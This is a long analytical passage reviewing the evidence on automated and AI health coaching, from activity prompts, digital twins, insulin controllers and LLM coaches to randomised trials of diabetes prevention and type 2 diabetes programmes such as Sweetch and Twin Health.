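*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports the first HeartSteps trial, with 44 adults over six weeks. Participants chose five times a day when the app could contact them, and each time it decided at random whether to send an activity suggestion. At the start, a suggestion increased steps over the next half hour by 66%, or 167 steps. Averaged over the whole trial, the increase was only 14%, or 35 steps on top of 253, with borderline evidence of any effect (p = 0.06). If the effect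 declined in a straight line, it would have reached zero after about four weeks.

Suggestions to go for a walk did better than the average suggestion, adding 271 steps at first and 59 on average. Suggestions only to break up sitting had no detectable effect on steps, unsurprisingly, since standing up and stretching adds few.

These gains are small. The app sent a suggestion 60% of the times the person was available, or at most about three a day. At 35 steps each, that adds about 105 steps a day, or roughly a minute of walking. This comes to about seven minutes a week, compared with the Diabetes Prevention Program's goal of 150.

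VALENTINE tested a schedule with fewer messages over six months. Golbus, Shi and colleagues reported the main results in *Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease*, and Atluri examined which messages worked. The 108 patients each chose four times a day, had a 25% chance of a text at each, and received about 0.9 texts a day. In the first 30 days, a text raised steps in the following hour by 17% among Fitbit users (95% confidence interval 7% to 28%) and by 10% among Apple Watch users (−1% to 20%). After that, the results differed between the two devices, so sending fewer messages didn't produce a clear lasting effect either.

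Tailoring did not explain the early gains. Texts that used the patient's name worked no better than texts without it, and neither the time of day nor the day of the week made a significant difference. Younger patients and men responded more in some of the analyses, but five of the 64 comparisons in Atluri's tables were significant, and about three would be expected by chance. All the texts took account of the weather and the time of day, so the trial can't show how untailored texts would have done.

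Using location to time suggestions showed no clear benefit in HeartSteps either. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) used the trial's data to estimate what would happen if the app sent suggestions only when people were at home or work. It found no sign that this would beat sending them whenever the person was available, but the confidence interval was wide enough that either approach could have a modest advantage.

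An algorithm rewarded only for steps in the next 30 minutes will tend to send a prompt whenever it can, even if each prompt makes the next one less effective. The *Off-Policy* analysis therefore judged a policy by its long-run average reward. The information available to the policy included the number of notifications the person had received in the previous week, so an algorithm can learn to send fewer.

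### Digital twins

Software can prompt a patient to walk without a model of the body, but it needs one to advise on a particular lunch, because two people can eat the same meal and have very different glucose levels an hour later. A digital twin is a computer model fitted to one patient's data and used to predict how that patient will respond to food, activity or drugs.

Building a model of a patient's glucose response requires data from a period when the patient wears a glucose sensor and records meals and activity. The software uses these data to estimate characteristics of the patient, such as how far glucose rises for each gram of carbohydrate and how much a walk lowers the peak. Some models use equations for how the body absorbs glucose and responds to insulin, while others find the patterns statistically. The software then uses the fitted model to predict the patient's glucose after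 a given meal and after some alternatives.

As a very simplified example, suppose a man's glucose typically rises by 1.2 mg/dL for each gram of carbohydrate. His glucose is 110 mg/dL, and he photographs a rice bowl that contains 90 g of carbohydrate. The model predicts a peak of 218 mg/dL (110 + 1.2 × 90) if he eats the whole bowl and 164 if he eats half. The app can show him both numbers before he starts eating. But the prediction can be no more accurate than the estimate of the meal. The 14 g average error for photographs in Nakagawa and Yamamoto would by itself shift the predicted peak by 17 mg/dL.

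The best known commercial version comes from the US company Twin Health. In TechTarget's *How digital twin tech could boost type 2 diabetes outcomes*, its chief medical officer describes a patient photographing a restaurant burrito bowl. The app rates the meal green, orange or red for that person, shows a predicted glucose curve, and offers options such as a smaller portion, a walk afterwards or fasting. She says the system collects 3,000 data points per patient each day. That figure reflects how often the sensors take readings (a glucose sensor that reports every five minutes supplies 288) and doesn't measure the accuracy of the predicted curves. Clinicians and health coaches follow the same data and can work with the patient's doctor to change medication, so trials of the programme test the combined effect of the model and the staff.

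Predicting what would happen if the patient behaved differently is harder than predicting what will happen next. Suppose a patient's glucose is lower on days when she walks after dinner. Walking may be the cause, or she may walk on days when she has had time to cook something lighter. A model trained only on her records can't separate the two explanations. The app could test the effect of walking by asking her to eat the same breakfast on several days and walk after it on half of them, chosen at random.

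*Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) applies the idea to activity and sleep. The researchers trained a model called SensorWM on wearable data from 96,957 people to project how a person's measurements would change if their behaviour did. An LLM uses these projections to write a 12-week plan that balances the predicted improvement against the effort required and goes through clinical safety checks. To test whether the projections improved the plans, the researchers asked lifestyle coaches and clinicians to judge plans from two LLM coaches, identical except that only one had access to the projections. The judges could assess whether a plan looked sensible and fitted the person, but the researchers would have to follow people for the 12 weeks to find out whether the projections come true.

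### The control loop in automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery systems turn a glucose prediction directly into a dose. Every few minutes, a sensor sends a glucose reading to an algorithm, which predicts future glucose from the reading, the direction glucose is moving, and how much insulin is still active from earlier doses. The algorithm compares its prediction with a target, and the pump then gives slightly more background insulin, slightly less, or none.

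The software must keep track of insulin from earlier doses. Suppose a patient's glucose is 190 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit lowers glucose by 40, so the patient needs two units. If 1.2 units from earlier doses are still active, only 0.8 more are needed, and the pump might give a fraction of that before checking again in five minutes. Insulin under the skin takes about an hour to reach its full effect, so glucose would still be near 190 at each reading. An algorithm that ignored earlier doses would give two units every time, or 24 units in an hour.

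Repeated checking corrects random sensor errors but not constant ones. If the sensor always reads 20 mg/dL too high, the loop will hold the patient's true glucose at 90 while the screen shows 110. A true value of 65 will show as 85, and the pump may stop insulin too late. Meals are also a weak point because carbohydrate raises glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it. Most systems therefore still prompt the patient to announce meals, and errors in carbohydrate counting still matter.

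These insulin controllers adapt to the patient slowly and within fixed limits, and engineers can test them on thousands of simulated patients before real patients use them. They do not experiment as Thompson sampling does, because a trial dose could put someone in hospital.

### LLM coaches

None of these designs can answer a question that nobody planned for, such as whether Ruth sleeps better after she walks. An LLM can understand the question but has difficulty with the data, because months of readings make a very long prompt, and LLMs can make arithmetic mistakes or describe patterns that aren't there.

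Google's first approach was to summarise the readings and train a model to interpret the summary. This model, the Personal Health Large Language Model (PH-LLM), is a version of Google's Gemini further trained on sleep and fitness. Six sleep specialists and seven fitness professionals helped create 857 case studies to train and test the model, using real users' data (Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model*). For each sleep case, an expert saw up to 29 days of measurements and wrote an interpretation, the likely causes and recommendations.

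Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* that PH-LLM scored 79% on multiple-choice questions in sleep medicine, against 76% for a sample of human experts, and 88% in fitness, against 71%. In case studies, raters found its fitness advice about as good as the experts'. Cosentino and colleagues found that the experts' sleep advice was still better, even though extra training had improved the model's use of the person's data.

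The more common approach now is to let the LLM use tools. *Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (2024) introduced the Personal Health Insights Agent (PHIA), in which the LLM works out what it needs, writes Python code or a web search, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it can answer. For Ruth's question, the code would find the days on which she walked briskly, average her sleep on the following nights, and compare this with the other nights. The LLM would then explain the result without doing the arithmetic itself. PHIA got 84% of objective numerical questions right, and human raters rated 83% of its answers to open-ended questions favourably.

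SAGE limits its LLM even more tightly. The model turns a question into a database query and then explains what the database returns. If the user asks about a night with no data, SAGE replies that no records exist, and if they ask about coffee, which it doesn't track, it replies that it can't answer. Lee and colleagues tested it on 90 invented questions. All the simple lookups and most of the comparisons worked, but a patient would be unlikely to notice the failures. In some queries, "this week" included future dates. In others, the software added together two devices' records of the same night.

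Wearable data can also reach an LLM through another predictive model. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), a health agent receives the SensorFM model's predictions along with the user's averages, and clinicians grade the agent's answers for qualities such as relevance and potential harm. *HiMe* (2026) is an agent that people can run on their own hardware, so their readings don't have to go to a company.

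Some systems use an LLM for only part of the process. In *VitalDiagnosis* (Xue, Lin and colleagues, 2026), thresholds and a small model detect an unusual reading, and a larger model then asks the patient a few questions about symptoms and possible causes. The system drafts a response, which a clinician must approve before it is used if the risk is high, but can confirm afterwards if the risk is low. HealthGuru, a sleep coach, uses an LLM for the conversation and a bandit algorithm that can learn which advice suits the person.

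*Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, large technology companies launched health assistants that connect to wearables or medical records. Google drew on an expert panel, professional fitness coaches and feedback from thousands of users to build its personal health coach, according to Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach*.

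### Several agents instead of one

The 2026 research systems divide the work among several LLM agents with different roles. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thoroughly tested one, which was built at Google. One agent analyses the data, another supplies medical knowledge, and a third coaches the user. A coordinating agent chooses which of them to use for each question and combines their answers.

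The data agent's largest gain over the plain Gemini model was in checking whether there was enough data to answer the question. The agent met this standard in 67% of its analysis plans, compared with 5% for Gemini alone. For a patient who wore their watch for only half the week, this may be the most important check. The agent's code passed 76% of expert-written tests at the first attempt, compared with 58% for Gemini alone.

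In live conversations, 45 users ranked the full system first 47% of the time, against 24% for PHIA, and three health experts ranked it first in 67% of conversations. It took 205 seconds per reply, compared with PHIA's 36, which is tolerable for a weekly review but too slow for someone in a lunch queue. Clinicians judged 15% of the medical agent's written health summaries capable of mild harm and 2% capable of moderate to severe harm. Heydari and colleagues ran these tests on Gemini 2.0, which was several versions old by the time of publication, so a newer model would probably do better.

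Several agents do not always give better advice than a single LLM. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (Yang, 2026) compared a group of agents with a single LLM that received the whole record. On 1,500 data questions, the agents scored 98.3% and the single LLM 97.9%, a difference of six questions, though the agents used less than half as much text. On questions that combined several requests, the agents' answers were clearer about their evidence, but their advice scored slightly lower for usefulness (3.0 against 3.2 out of 5). Another copy of the same LLM judged the answers.

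Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much lower scores with *LifeAgentBench*, a benchmark of 22,573 questions on the diet, sleep, activity and mood records of 100 people. The best of 13 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 58.9% correctly. Yang's single LLM was the same model, so the gap between 58.9% and 97.9% comes from the questions. Yang mostly asked for figures from one invented person's month. Tian and colleagues also asked for averages over long periods, lists with several items and conditions that combined diet with sleep. Comparisons between users made up 40% of their questions, and a patient's own coach would rarely have to make them.

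Finding the right data was the main obstacle. When the models wrote their own database queries, the queries that ran returned all the necessary records only 29% of the time on average. With the right records, GPT-4o answered 96% of questions correctly. Tian and colleagues then gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, tools for retrieval and calculation and made it break each question into steps. Its accuracy on the hardest questions rose from under 10% to 40%.

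### Benchmark scores and patients' health

An assistant that answers four in ten benchmark questions about a patient's records incorrectly isn't ready to advise the patient. A high score is harder to interpret, because the benchmark tests only whether the assistant can answer questions from the records.

One reason is that the records may be wrong. Tian and colleagues built their questions on data in which they had already dealt with missing and abnormal values. When Ruth forgot to log her dinner, even an assistant with a perfect score would have reported that she ate about 700 calories that day.

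Users' satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to the quality of the coaching. The participants in Heydari and colleagues' study spoke on behalf of a profile matched to their own health conditions and did not have to live with the advice. They were also less discerning than the experts, who saw an advantage about three times as large when the team compared its coaching agent with plain Gemini.

Even excellent advice helps only if the patient acts on it, and the HeartSteps prompts show that a sensible, well-timed suggestion may achieve little after a few weeks. Heydari and colleagues state that their evaluation is not evidence of lasting behaviour change or better health, which would require people to use the system for themselves over many sessions. The HealthGuru study came closer to providing such evidence, because it followed users for eight weeks and found that their sleep improved, according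 to *Uncertainty-aware federated temporal learning with explainable LLM-based coaching*.

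## Can automated coaching prevent diabetes?

No trial has yet shown that automated coaching prevents diabetes. Few people with prediabetes develop diabetes in any one year, so researchers mostly measure weight loss, falls in HbA1c and increases in exercise, which should lower the risk. The most direct test is *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025), a trial that compared the fully automated app Sweetch with human coaches.

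### The Johns Hopkins trial

The researchers, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, enrolled 368 adults who had prediabetes and were overweight or obese at hospitals in Baltimore and in Reading, Pennsylvania. The median age was 58, and 71% were women. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to the app and 185 to one of four coach-led courses, which had moved to group video calls because of the pandemic.

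After making the referral, the researchers did nothing to encourage either group to take part. They measured everyone at six and twelve months and asked them to wear an activity monitor for one week a month. Participants had to avoid drugs that affect weight or glucose, such as metformin and the GLP-1 drugs now widely used for weight loss. Sweetch did not use an LLM. Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) point out in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* that Sweetch's maker updated the app during the trial, adding meal logging by photograph, so not everyone used the same version.

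More people started the app than the coaching (93% against 83%), and more completed it (64% against 50%). To count as a success, a participant had to keep their HbA1c below 6.5% throughout the year and meet at least one of three targets for weight, activity or HbA1c. In the app group 58 people succeeded (31.7%), and in the coached group 59 did (31.9%). At the lower confidence limit, the app's success rate was 8.2 percentage points below the coaches', within the 15-point margin, so the app passed the noninferiority test. The trial was too small to rule out a deficit of 8.2 points, which would mean about a quarter fewer successes than with coaching.

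The US National Institutes of Health funded the trial. The app's maker and the providers of the coach-led courses were paid for their services, and the course providers took no part in analysing the data, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025).

### The three targets separately

Ekwunife and colleagues list the result for each target. The last column gives the lower limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval, in percentage points.

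| Result at 12 months | App | Human coaches | Difference | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any target (the main result) | 58 of 183 (31.7%) | 59 of 185 (31.9%) | −0.2 | −8.2 |
| Lost 5% of weight | 31 of 183 (16.9%) | 37 of 185 (20.0%) | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Lost 4% and averaged 150 minutes of activity a week | 23 of 183 (12.6%) | 23 of 185 (12.4%) | 0.1 | −5.5 |
| Lowered HbA1c by 0.2 points | 35 of 130 (26.9%) | 35 of 130 (26.9%) | 0.0 | −9.1 |

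Weight loss is the most important of the three, because it was the main goal of the original Diabetes Prevention Program (DPP). The coaches did slightly better on it, though the difference could easily be due to chance. At the lower limit, the app would have helped only about 10% of its users lose 5% of their weight, half the coaches' rate. The coaches' 20% was unremarkable, since 13.5% to 35.5% of participants usually reach this target in community courses, according to *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching in Landmark Trial* (Halsey, 2025). In the original trial, 38% of the lifestyle group still met a harder target of 7% weight loss at their latest visit.

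Whether participants met the combined weight and activity target depended mostly on weight, because many were already active. Lalani and colleagues found that 151 people from the app group had a median activity of 250 minutes a week at the start, above the 150-minute goal.

This combined target has also caused some confusion about the trial's main result. The abstract of Ekwunife and colleagues' review gives the "combined 12-month outcome" as 12.6% for the app against 12.4% for the coaches, and leaves out the main result of 31.7% against 31.9%. Someone who read only the abstract would conclude that one participant in eight succeeded, when nearly one in three did. The 15-point margin is also meaningless at such low rates. An app that helped nobody reach the combined target would have trailed the coaches by 12.4 points, which is within the margin, and would have failed the test only because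 of the allowance for chance.

The HbA1c target is the easiest to meet by chance. It applied only to the 130 people in each group whose HbA1c was in the prediabetes range at the first visit. If people's average glucose stayed the same all year, and the difference between two readings from the same person had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, about 16% would show a fall of 0.2 points or more without any treatment. In the trial, 27% had such a fall in each group.

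The table does not show how many participants met only the HbA1c target, because some met more than one. Of the 58 successes in the app group, 31 may have lost 5% of their weight, so as many as 27 may have succeeded on HbA1c alone. The equivalent figure for the coached group is 22 of 59. Up to about half of the app's successes may therefore reflect a change in HbA1c that often happens by chance.

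### Coaching that half the group completed

The case for the app is that coach-led courses prevent diabetes and that the app does about as well as a coach-led course. The trial tested only the second claim. For the first, Johns Hopkins Medicine's announcement cites the original programme's 58% reduction in diabetes, but that programme's case managers taught people one to one, while the coaches in the new trial taught groups by video. Later versions of the programme usually achieve about half the original effect, according to *The Outsized Significance of A New Study of AI in Diabetes Prevention* (Shaywitz, 2025).

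Only 93 of the 185 people in the coached group completed the course, though completion did not require much. Under the trial's protocol, they had to attend at least eight sessions in the first six months and still be attending at least nine months after they began. App users had to use the app in at least eight weeks of the first six months, and their last week of use had to come nine months after they installed it. Using an app for eight weeks may take far less effort than attending eight classes, so the app's higher completion rate is weak evidence that its users did more.

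Completing the coaching also seems to have made little difference. Halsey reports that 74% of the successful app users had completed the programme, compared with 56% of those in the coached group. These figures imply that about 43 of the 117 completers in the app group succeeded (37%), against 15 of the 66 others (23%). In the coached group, about 33 of the 93 completers succeeded (35%), against 26 of the 92 others (28%). The 92 included 32 people who never started the course.

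Mathioudakis and colleagues suggest that people can benefit from structured coaching without attending much of it, whereas an app helps only if they keep using it. A less favourable explanation is that many participants would have succeeded without any programme. They had volunteered for a diabetes trial, many were already active, and some would have met the HbA1c target by chance. The gap between completers and others in the app group doesn't show which explanation is right, because motivated people are more likely both to keep using an app and to lose weight.

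Shaywitz notes that the coaches did slightly better among the people they reached. Their success rate was 39% (59 of 153) and the app's was 34% (58 of 171), assuming that everyone who succeeded had started their programme. That assumption may be wrong, because some of the 32 people who never started the coaching could have succeeded on their own.

The researchers arranged free places and short waits, which probably helped the coaches, and the move to video may have helped too. Leigh Perreault, who wrote the editorial published with the trial, noted that more people took part in the video sessions than usually attend in person. Outside a trial, many people referred to a coach never start, so the app's advantage in getting people to begin could be larger. But Perreault also warned that the participants were relatively motivated and comfortable with technology, according to ConscienHealth's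 *Can AI Replace Human Coaches for Diabetes Prevention?* (2025). Such people may do unusually well with an app.

The trial is good evidence that referring such people to this app works about as well as referring them to the coaching that American health systems now provide. It had no untreated group, so it can't show how much either programme achieves. The two groups would have had similar results even if neither programme had any effect.

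### Automated programmes compared with no programme

Unlike the Johns Hopkins trial, an older trial had an untreated group. Block, Azar and colleagues (2015), in *Diabetes Prevention and Weight Loss with a Fully Automated Behavioral Intervention*, tested Alive-PD, a programme with no human coaching. It sent weekly emails suggesting small goals for diet and activity, and included a website, a phone app and automated phone calls. An algorithm tailored the goals to each person's questionnaire answers and later progress. The team randomly assigned 339 patients of a California medical group to start at once or after six months, and compared the groups at six months.

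| Average change at six months | Alive-PD | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −3.26 kg | −1.26 kg | −2.00 kg |
| Fasting glucose | −7.36 mg/dL | −2.19 mg/dL | −5.17 mg/dL |
| HbA1c | −0.26 points | −0.18 points | −0.08 points |

Alive-PD helped, but people on the waiting list, who had received only five to ten minutes of advice, also lowered their HbA1c by 0.18 points on average, almost enough to meet the Johns Hopkins target. Without a control group, the full fall of 0.26 points would have appeared to be the effect of Alive-PD, though it was more than three times the difference between the programme and the waiting list. Without treatment, people in the Johns Hopkins trial would probably have had a smaller fall than 0.18 points, since an average fall of that size would have taken nearly half of them to the target, and only 27% of either group reached it.

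Block and colleagues report confidence intervals that are far too narrow, such as 3.25 to 3.26 kg for the average weight loss with Alive-PD. For 163 people, an interval that narrow would require everyone's weight to have changed by the same amount, give or take some tens of grams. The averages may well be right, but the true uncertainty must be much larger. Several of the investigators worked for the company that made the programme. The participants were mostly men, and 83% had a college degree. Their average HbA1c at the start was in the normal range, at 5.6%, because people could qualify on high fasting glucose alone.

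Pooled trial results are similar. *Effectiveness of Smartphone Application‐Based Interventions to Prevent Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (Suhlrie, Abdelmalak and colleagues, 2025) covers 18 randomised trials of apps for people with prediabetes, including Alive-PD, with 6,156 participants in total. On average, the apps reduced weight by 1.35 kg more than the control treatment (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 2.48) and HbA1c by 0.08 points more (0.05 to 0.10). For Ruth, who started at 88 kg, losing 1.35 kg would be a 1.5% reduction, far short of the 5% target.

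These averages probably understate what an app achieves compared with nothing, because the control groups in six trials also used an app or a device. They also cover various products, many without AI and some with face-to-face support. Trials with more human support did not have significantly better results, but so few trials could easily miss a real difference. The longest follow-up was 12 months, and Suhlrie and colleagues found no evidence on whether the apps reduced the number of people who developed diabetes.

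People with no coach-led course nearby can choose only between an app and nothing. Ekwunife and colleagues argue that health systems should judge these apps mainly against having no programme, since their clearest advantage is getting more people into some kind of programme. On current evidence the average benefit over no programme is small, but it could still be worthwhile if the app is cheap enough to offer to everyone.

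### Studies without a control group

Most of the other evidence on AI coaching comes from the companies that sell it. Of the eleven studies in Ekwunife and colleagues' review, ten tested commercial products, and only the Johns Hopkins trial was randomised. The reviewers rated five studies good, three fair and three poor, but they used a separate checklist for each type of study, so a study without a control group could still be rated good.

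A study of Lark, an app that coaches people by text conversation, shows how such results can mislead. The study, written entirely by Lark employees, reported an average weight loss of 4.1% after a year, close to the 5% target. But that average covers only the 414 of 3,933 participants (10.5%) who recorded a weight at 12 months. If everyone else had stayed the same weight, the average loss would have been 0.4%. The true average is probably between these figures, since some people who stopped weighing themselves will have lost weight and others gained it.

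Two studies combined glucose sensors with software that predicts how the user will respond to food. Glucose improved within 12 weeks in both studies, but neither had a control group, so the improvement could have come from the software, from seeing the sensor's readings or from regression to the mean. The two chatbot studies enrolled 13 and 23 adolescents and did not measure weight or glucose. None of the eleven studies provides good evidence on LLM coaches, and Ekwunife and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to these coaches.

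### What the AI contributes

Even when a programme works, the benefit may come from the connected scale, the weekly goal and the year of attention rather than from the AI. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management*, a 2026 review, reports that few studies separate these contributions. In the Johns Hopkins trial, app users rated the scale and the tracking tools as more helpful than the AI's prompts.

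*Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mobile Health Intervention (mDiabetes) to Reduce Diabetes Risk Behaviors* (Chadwick, Jaswal and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-chosen messages with fixed ones in rural India. Adults without diabetes received two WhatsApp messages a week for six months. Everyone in one group received the same messages, while a reinforcement learning algorithm chose the messages for the other group. The algorithm used an initial questionnaire to score each person's diet, activity and knowledge of diabetes, and sent more messages on the subjects where they scored low. It also sent two follow-up questions each week and received a reward when the person's score improved.

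The AI-chosen messages worked no better than the standard ones. The change in body mass index was the same in both groups, and so were the odds of being active for at least 30 minutes a day (odds ratio 1.0, 95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.3). Part of the reason may be that the algorithm had few messages to choose from. The standard programme has 57 messages, and two a week for six months is about 52. If the algorithm drew on the same set, people in both groups would have received nearly all the same messages in a different order. The algorithm's reward also depended on what people reported rather than on their weight or measured activity.

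The Indian study is inconclusive because it did not assign people at random and its confidence interval for body mass index ran from 0.6 lower to 0.5 higher with AI. Apps in Suhlrie and colleagues' pooled trials lowered body mass index by 0.53 on average, so the Indian study does not rule out that personalising the messages adds as much as a whole app usually achieves.

Personalising the diet has better support. In a trial of 225 adults with prediabetes, one group followed diets chosen by an algorithm to limit each person's glucose rises after meals, and the other followed a Mediterranean diet. After six months, HbA1c had fallen by 0.16 points with the personalised diet and 0.08 with the Mediterranean one. Time with glucose above 140 mg/dL fell by 1.3 hours a day, compared with 0.3, and the differences lasted through 12 months, according to *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized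 nutrition interventions*, a 2026 review. Both groups met dietitians regularly, so the programme was only partly automated, and the dietitians alone are unlikely to explain the difference. But only the personalised group received live feedback from the glucose sensor, which may have helped them as much as the algorithm's choice of food.

### A trial that could answer the question

A trial to test whether an app prevents diabetes would need an untreated or waiting-list group and several years of follow-up. Suppose 5% of untreated people develop diabetes each year, and the app achieves a 29% reduction, half the original programme's effect. After three years, 14.3% of the untreated group and 10.1% of the app group would have diabetes, so 24 people would have to use the app for three years to prevent one case. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need almost 1,000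 people in each group, or more than five times the Johns Hopkins enrolment across both groups.

The trial could be much smaller if it recruited people at higher risk. In the original trial, 11% of the placebo group developed diabetes each year, and at that rate about 400 people per group would be enough. Such a trial would also have to account for GLP-1 drugs, which the Johns Hopkins participants had to avoid. A physician who rated Mathioudakis and colleagues' paper for a McMaster University service expected these drugs to appreciably outperform both the app and the coaches.

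## Does it help people who already have type 2 diabetes?

Programmes that combine software with human coaches can lower glucose in people with type 2 diabetes, at least over the three to twelve months that most trials last. In three randomised trials of such programmes, HbA1c fell by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points more than with usual care. The corresponding figure for the prevention apps that Suhlrie and colleagues pooled was 0.08 points. A fourth trial showed no clear gain. People with diabetes start with higher glucose, so it has further to fall. They also take glucose-lowering drugs, and when a programme changes the drugs as well as the patient's habits, its effect is harder to interpret.

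### The Twin Health trial

The most striking result comes from a trial of Twin Health's programme, which uses a digital twin, a computer model of the patient, to predict how a meal will affect their glucose. Pantalone, Xiao and colleagues report the trial in *Type 2 Diabetes Pharmacotherapy De-Escalation Through AI-Enabled Lifestyle Modifications* (2025). They randomly assigned 150 adults with a body mass index of at least 27, 100 to the programme and 50 to usual care. On average, the patients were 58.5 years old, had lived with diabetes for about nine years and had an HbA1c of 7.2%, according to Cleveland Clinic (2025), which ran the trial.

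| Result at 12 months | Twin Health | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c below 6.5% on no glucose-lowering drug except metformin (the main result) | 71.0% | 2.4% |
| The same, held for at least the previous 90 days | 52.5% | 2.8% |
| Average change in HbA1c | −1.3 points | −0.3 points |
| Average change in weight | −8.6% | −4.6% |

The main result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate was 60.1% to 80.0% in the programme group and 0.5% to 11.6% in usual care, a gap of nearly 50 percentage points. Dropout doesn't explain the result either. Twelve people left the programme group and two left usual care, but even counting all twelve as failures, the programme's success rate would still be about 62%.

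The definition of success explains more, because a patient had to have low glucose while taking no drug except metformin. If Ruth's blood test had confirmed diabetes, and a year later she had an HbA1c of 6.1% on metformin and a GLP-1 drug, her doctor would be pleased, but she would have counted as a failure in this trial.

The programme also gave patients a much better chance of coming off their drugs than usual care did. Its licensed clinicians used the glucose sensor's data to adjust patients' drugs and stop them where possible, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Randomized Clinical Trial Demonstrates AI-Supported Coaching Program Improved Outcomes*. In usual care, doctors add drugs progressively to bring glucose down, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Digital Twin Precision Treatment*. Neither source mentions any attempt to take the usual-care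 group off drugs, and that group's use of each type of drug rose or barely changed.

The entry rules widened this difference. People whose HbA1c was already below 6.5% could join if they took at least one glucose-lowering drug. If that drug was not metformin, such a patient in the programme could meet the trial's target by keeping glucose low while clinicians withdrew the drug. In usual care, the same patient would probably stay on the drug because it was working, and so miss the target.

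A rough calculation suggests that if patients were judged on glucose alone, the gap would be around 40 percentage points instead of 69, which is still a very large effect. If both groups started at 7.2%, usual care ended at about 6.9% and the programme at about 5.9%. With a standard deviation of one point, about a third of the usual-care patients and nearly three-quarters of the programme's patients would have been below 6.5%.

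The average changes are the better evidence for the programme. HbA1c fell by a full point more than in usual care, even though the patients were taking fewer drugs. They also lost more weight than patients in usual care, despite many of them stopping GLP-1 drugs, which usually leads to weight gain.

### Which drugs the patients stopped

| Share of the programme group taking each drug | Start | 12 months |
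|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 drugs | 41% | 6% |
| DPP-4 inhibitors | 33% | 3% |
| Sulfonylureas | 31% | 17% |
| SGLT2 inhibitors | 27% | 1% |
| Insulin | 24% | 13% |

Use of insulin and of sulfonylureas, which make the pancreas release more insulin, fell by about half. These are the drugs here most likely to push glucose dangerously low, so patients have the most to gain in safety from stopping them. Use of GLP-1 drugs and of SGLT2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, fell almost to zero. Both types can protect the heart and kidneys of high-risk patients, and lowering glucose through a better diet may not replace that protection.

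Pantalone told TechTarget that he was not arguing against GLP-1 drugs, especially for patients who also take them for another condition such as chronic kidney disease. The trial can't show whether the patients with the most to lose from stopping could do so safely, because it excluded people with heart failure, severely impaired kidneys, or a heart attack or stroke in the previous year. *Use of Digital Twin Technology Enabled Significant HbA1c Reduction and Medication Tapering* (Halsey, 2025) repeats Twin Health's figure that 85% of patients eliminated GLP-1 therapy. That matches the table (35 of the 41 points), but it treats stopping the drug as a benefit regardless of why the patient was taking it.

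The 71% is also not a remission rate, because remission usually means an HbA1c below 6.5% for at least three months without any glucose-lowering drug. According to its registry entry, the trial set out to test remission, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people reached the target without these drugs. Cleveland Clinic reports that all participants had a prescription for metformin, so few could have qualified as in remission.

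### Beyond the first year

Patients who bring their diabetes under control often relapse. In six US health systems, 2.9% of more than 556,000 patients achieved remission over three years without weight-loss surgery, and 36.9% of those relapsed within that time, according to ACP's *Type 2 diabetes remission more likely in patients taking fewer medications* (2025). In the Twin Health trial, the drop from 71.0% to 52.5% in the table means that about a quarter of the patients who reached the target had not yet held it for 90 days.

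In the trial's optional second year, the usual-care patients can switch to the programme. That year can therefore show whether the first group keeps its gains, but not how it would compare with people who never had the programme. BiotechHunter's *Randomized Controlled Trial of Digital Twin Precision Treatment*, a copy of the registry entry, gives 29 November 2026 as the completion date, and Twin Health's *Personalized care, significant results* promises second-year findings.

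Earlier studies of the company's programme also found improvements and have the same limit. Freethink's *Digital twins are an effective new way to control your metabolism* reports that in a previous trial, HbA1c fell from 9% to 6% with the programme and from 8.5% to 8.2% without it, and 73% of the programme's patients went into remission. An outside researcher cautioned in the article that the trial had lasted only a year. *One-year outcomes of a digital twin intervention for type 2 diabetes* covers 1,853 paying or insured customers who completed a year. On average, their HbA1c fell by 1.8 percentage points and the number of diabetes drugs they took fell from 1.9 to 0.5. That study had no control group, so it adds evidence that ordinary customers can come off drugs but shows little about how much of the fall in HbA1c the programme caused.

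The registry lists the Cleveland Clinic as the trial's lead sponsor and Twin Health as collaborator, and Lisa Shah, Twin Health's chief medical officer, co-wrote the paper. Pantalone and colleagues acknowledge that results from a single centre may not apply elsewhere. A trial at several centres, run by researchers without ties to the company, would provide more useful evidence than a longer follow-up of the same 150 people.

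### What the digital twin contributed

The programme group received much more than a prediction model. Each patient had a glucose sensor, a watch, a connected scale and a blood pressure monitor. The app sent up to 15 updated recommendations a week, and patients could scan a barcode in a shop to see a food's colour rating. Their daily step target rose from 5,000 to at least 7,000, and their plan included 20 minutes of strength training three times a week. Human coaches messaged patients daily for the first ten days and then as needed, and held six video calls over the year. Clinicians managed the drugs.

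Usual care didn't include this package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. The sensor alone may have taught patients a lot, since people who see their glucose rise after a bowl of rice don't need an algorithm to make the connection. Pantalone credits the frequent contact with coaches and the simplicity of the colours, which spared people from working out carbohydrates from food labels. A fixed list of green and red foods would be just as simple, so the digital twin adds something only if its colours differ from such a list in ways that matter for the individual patient.

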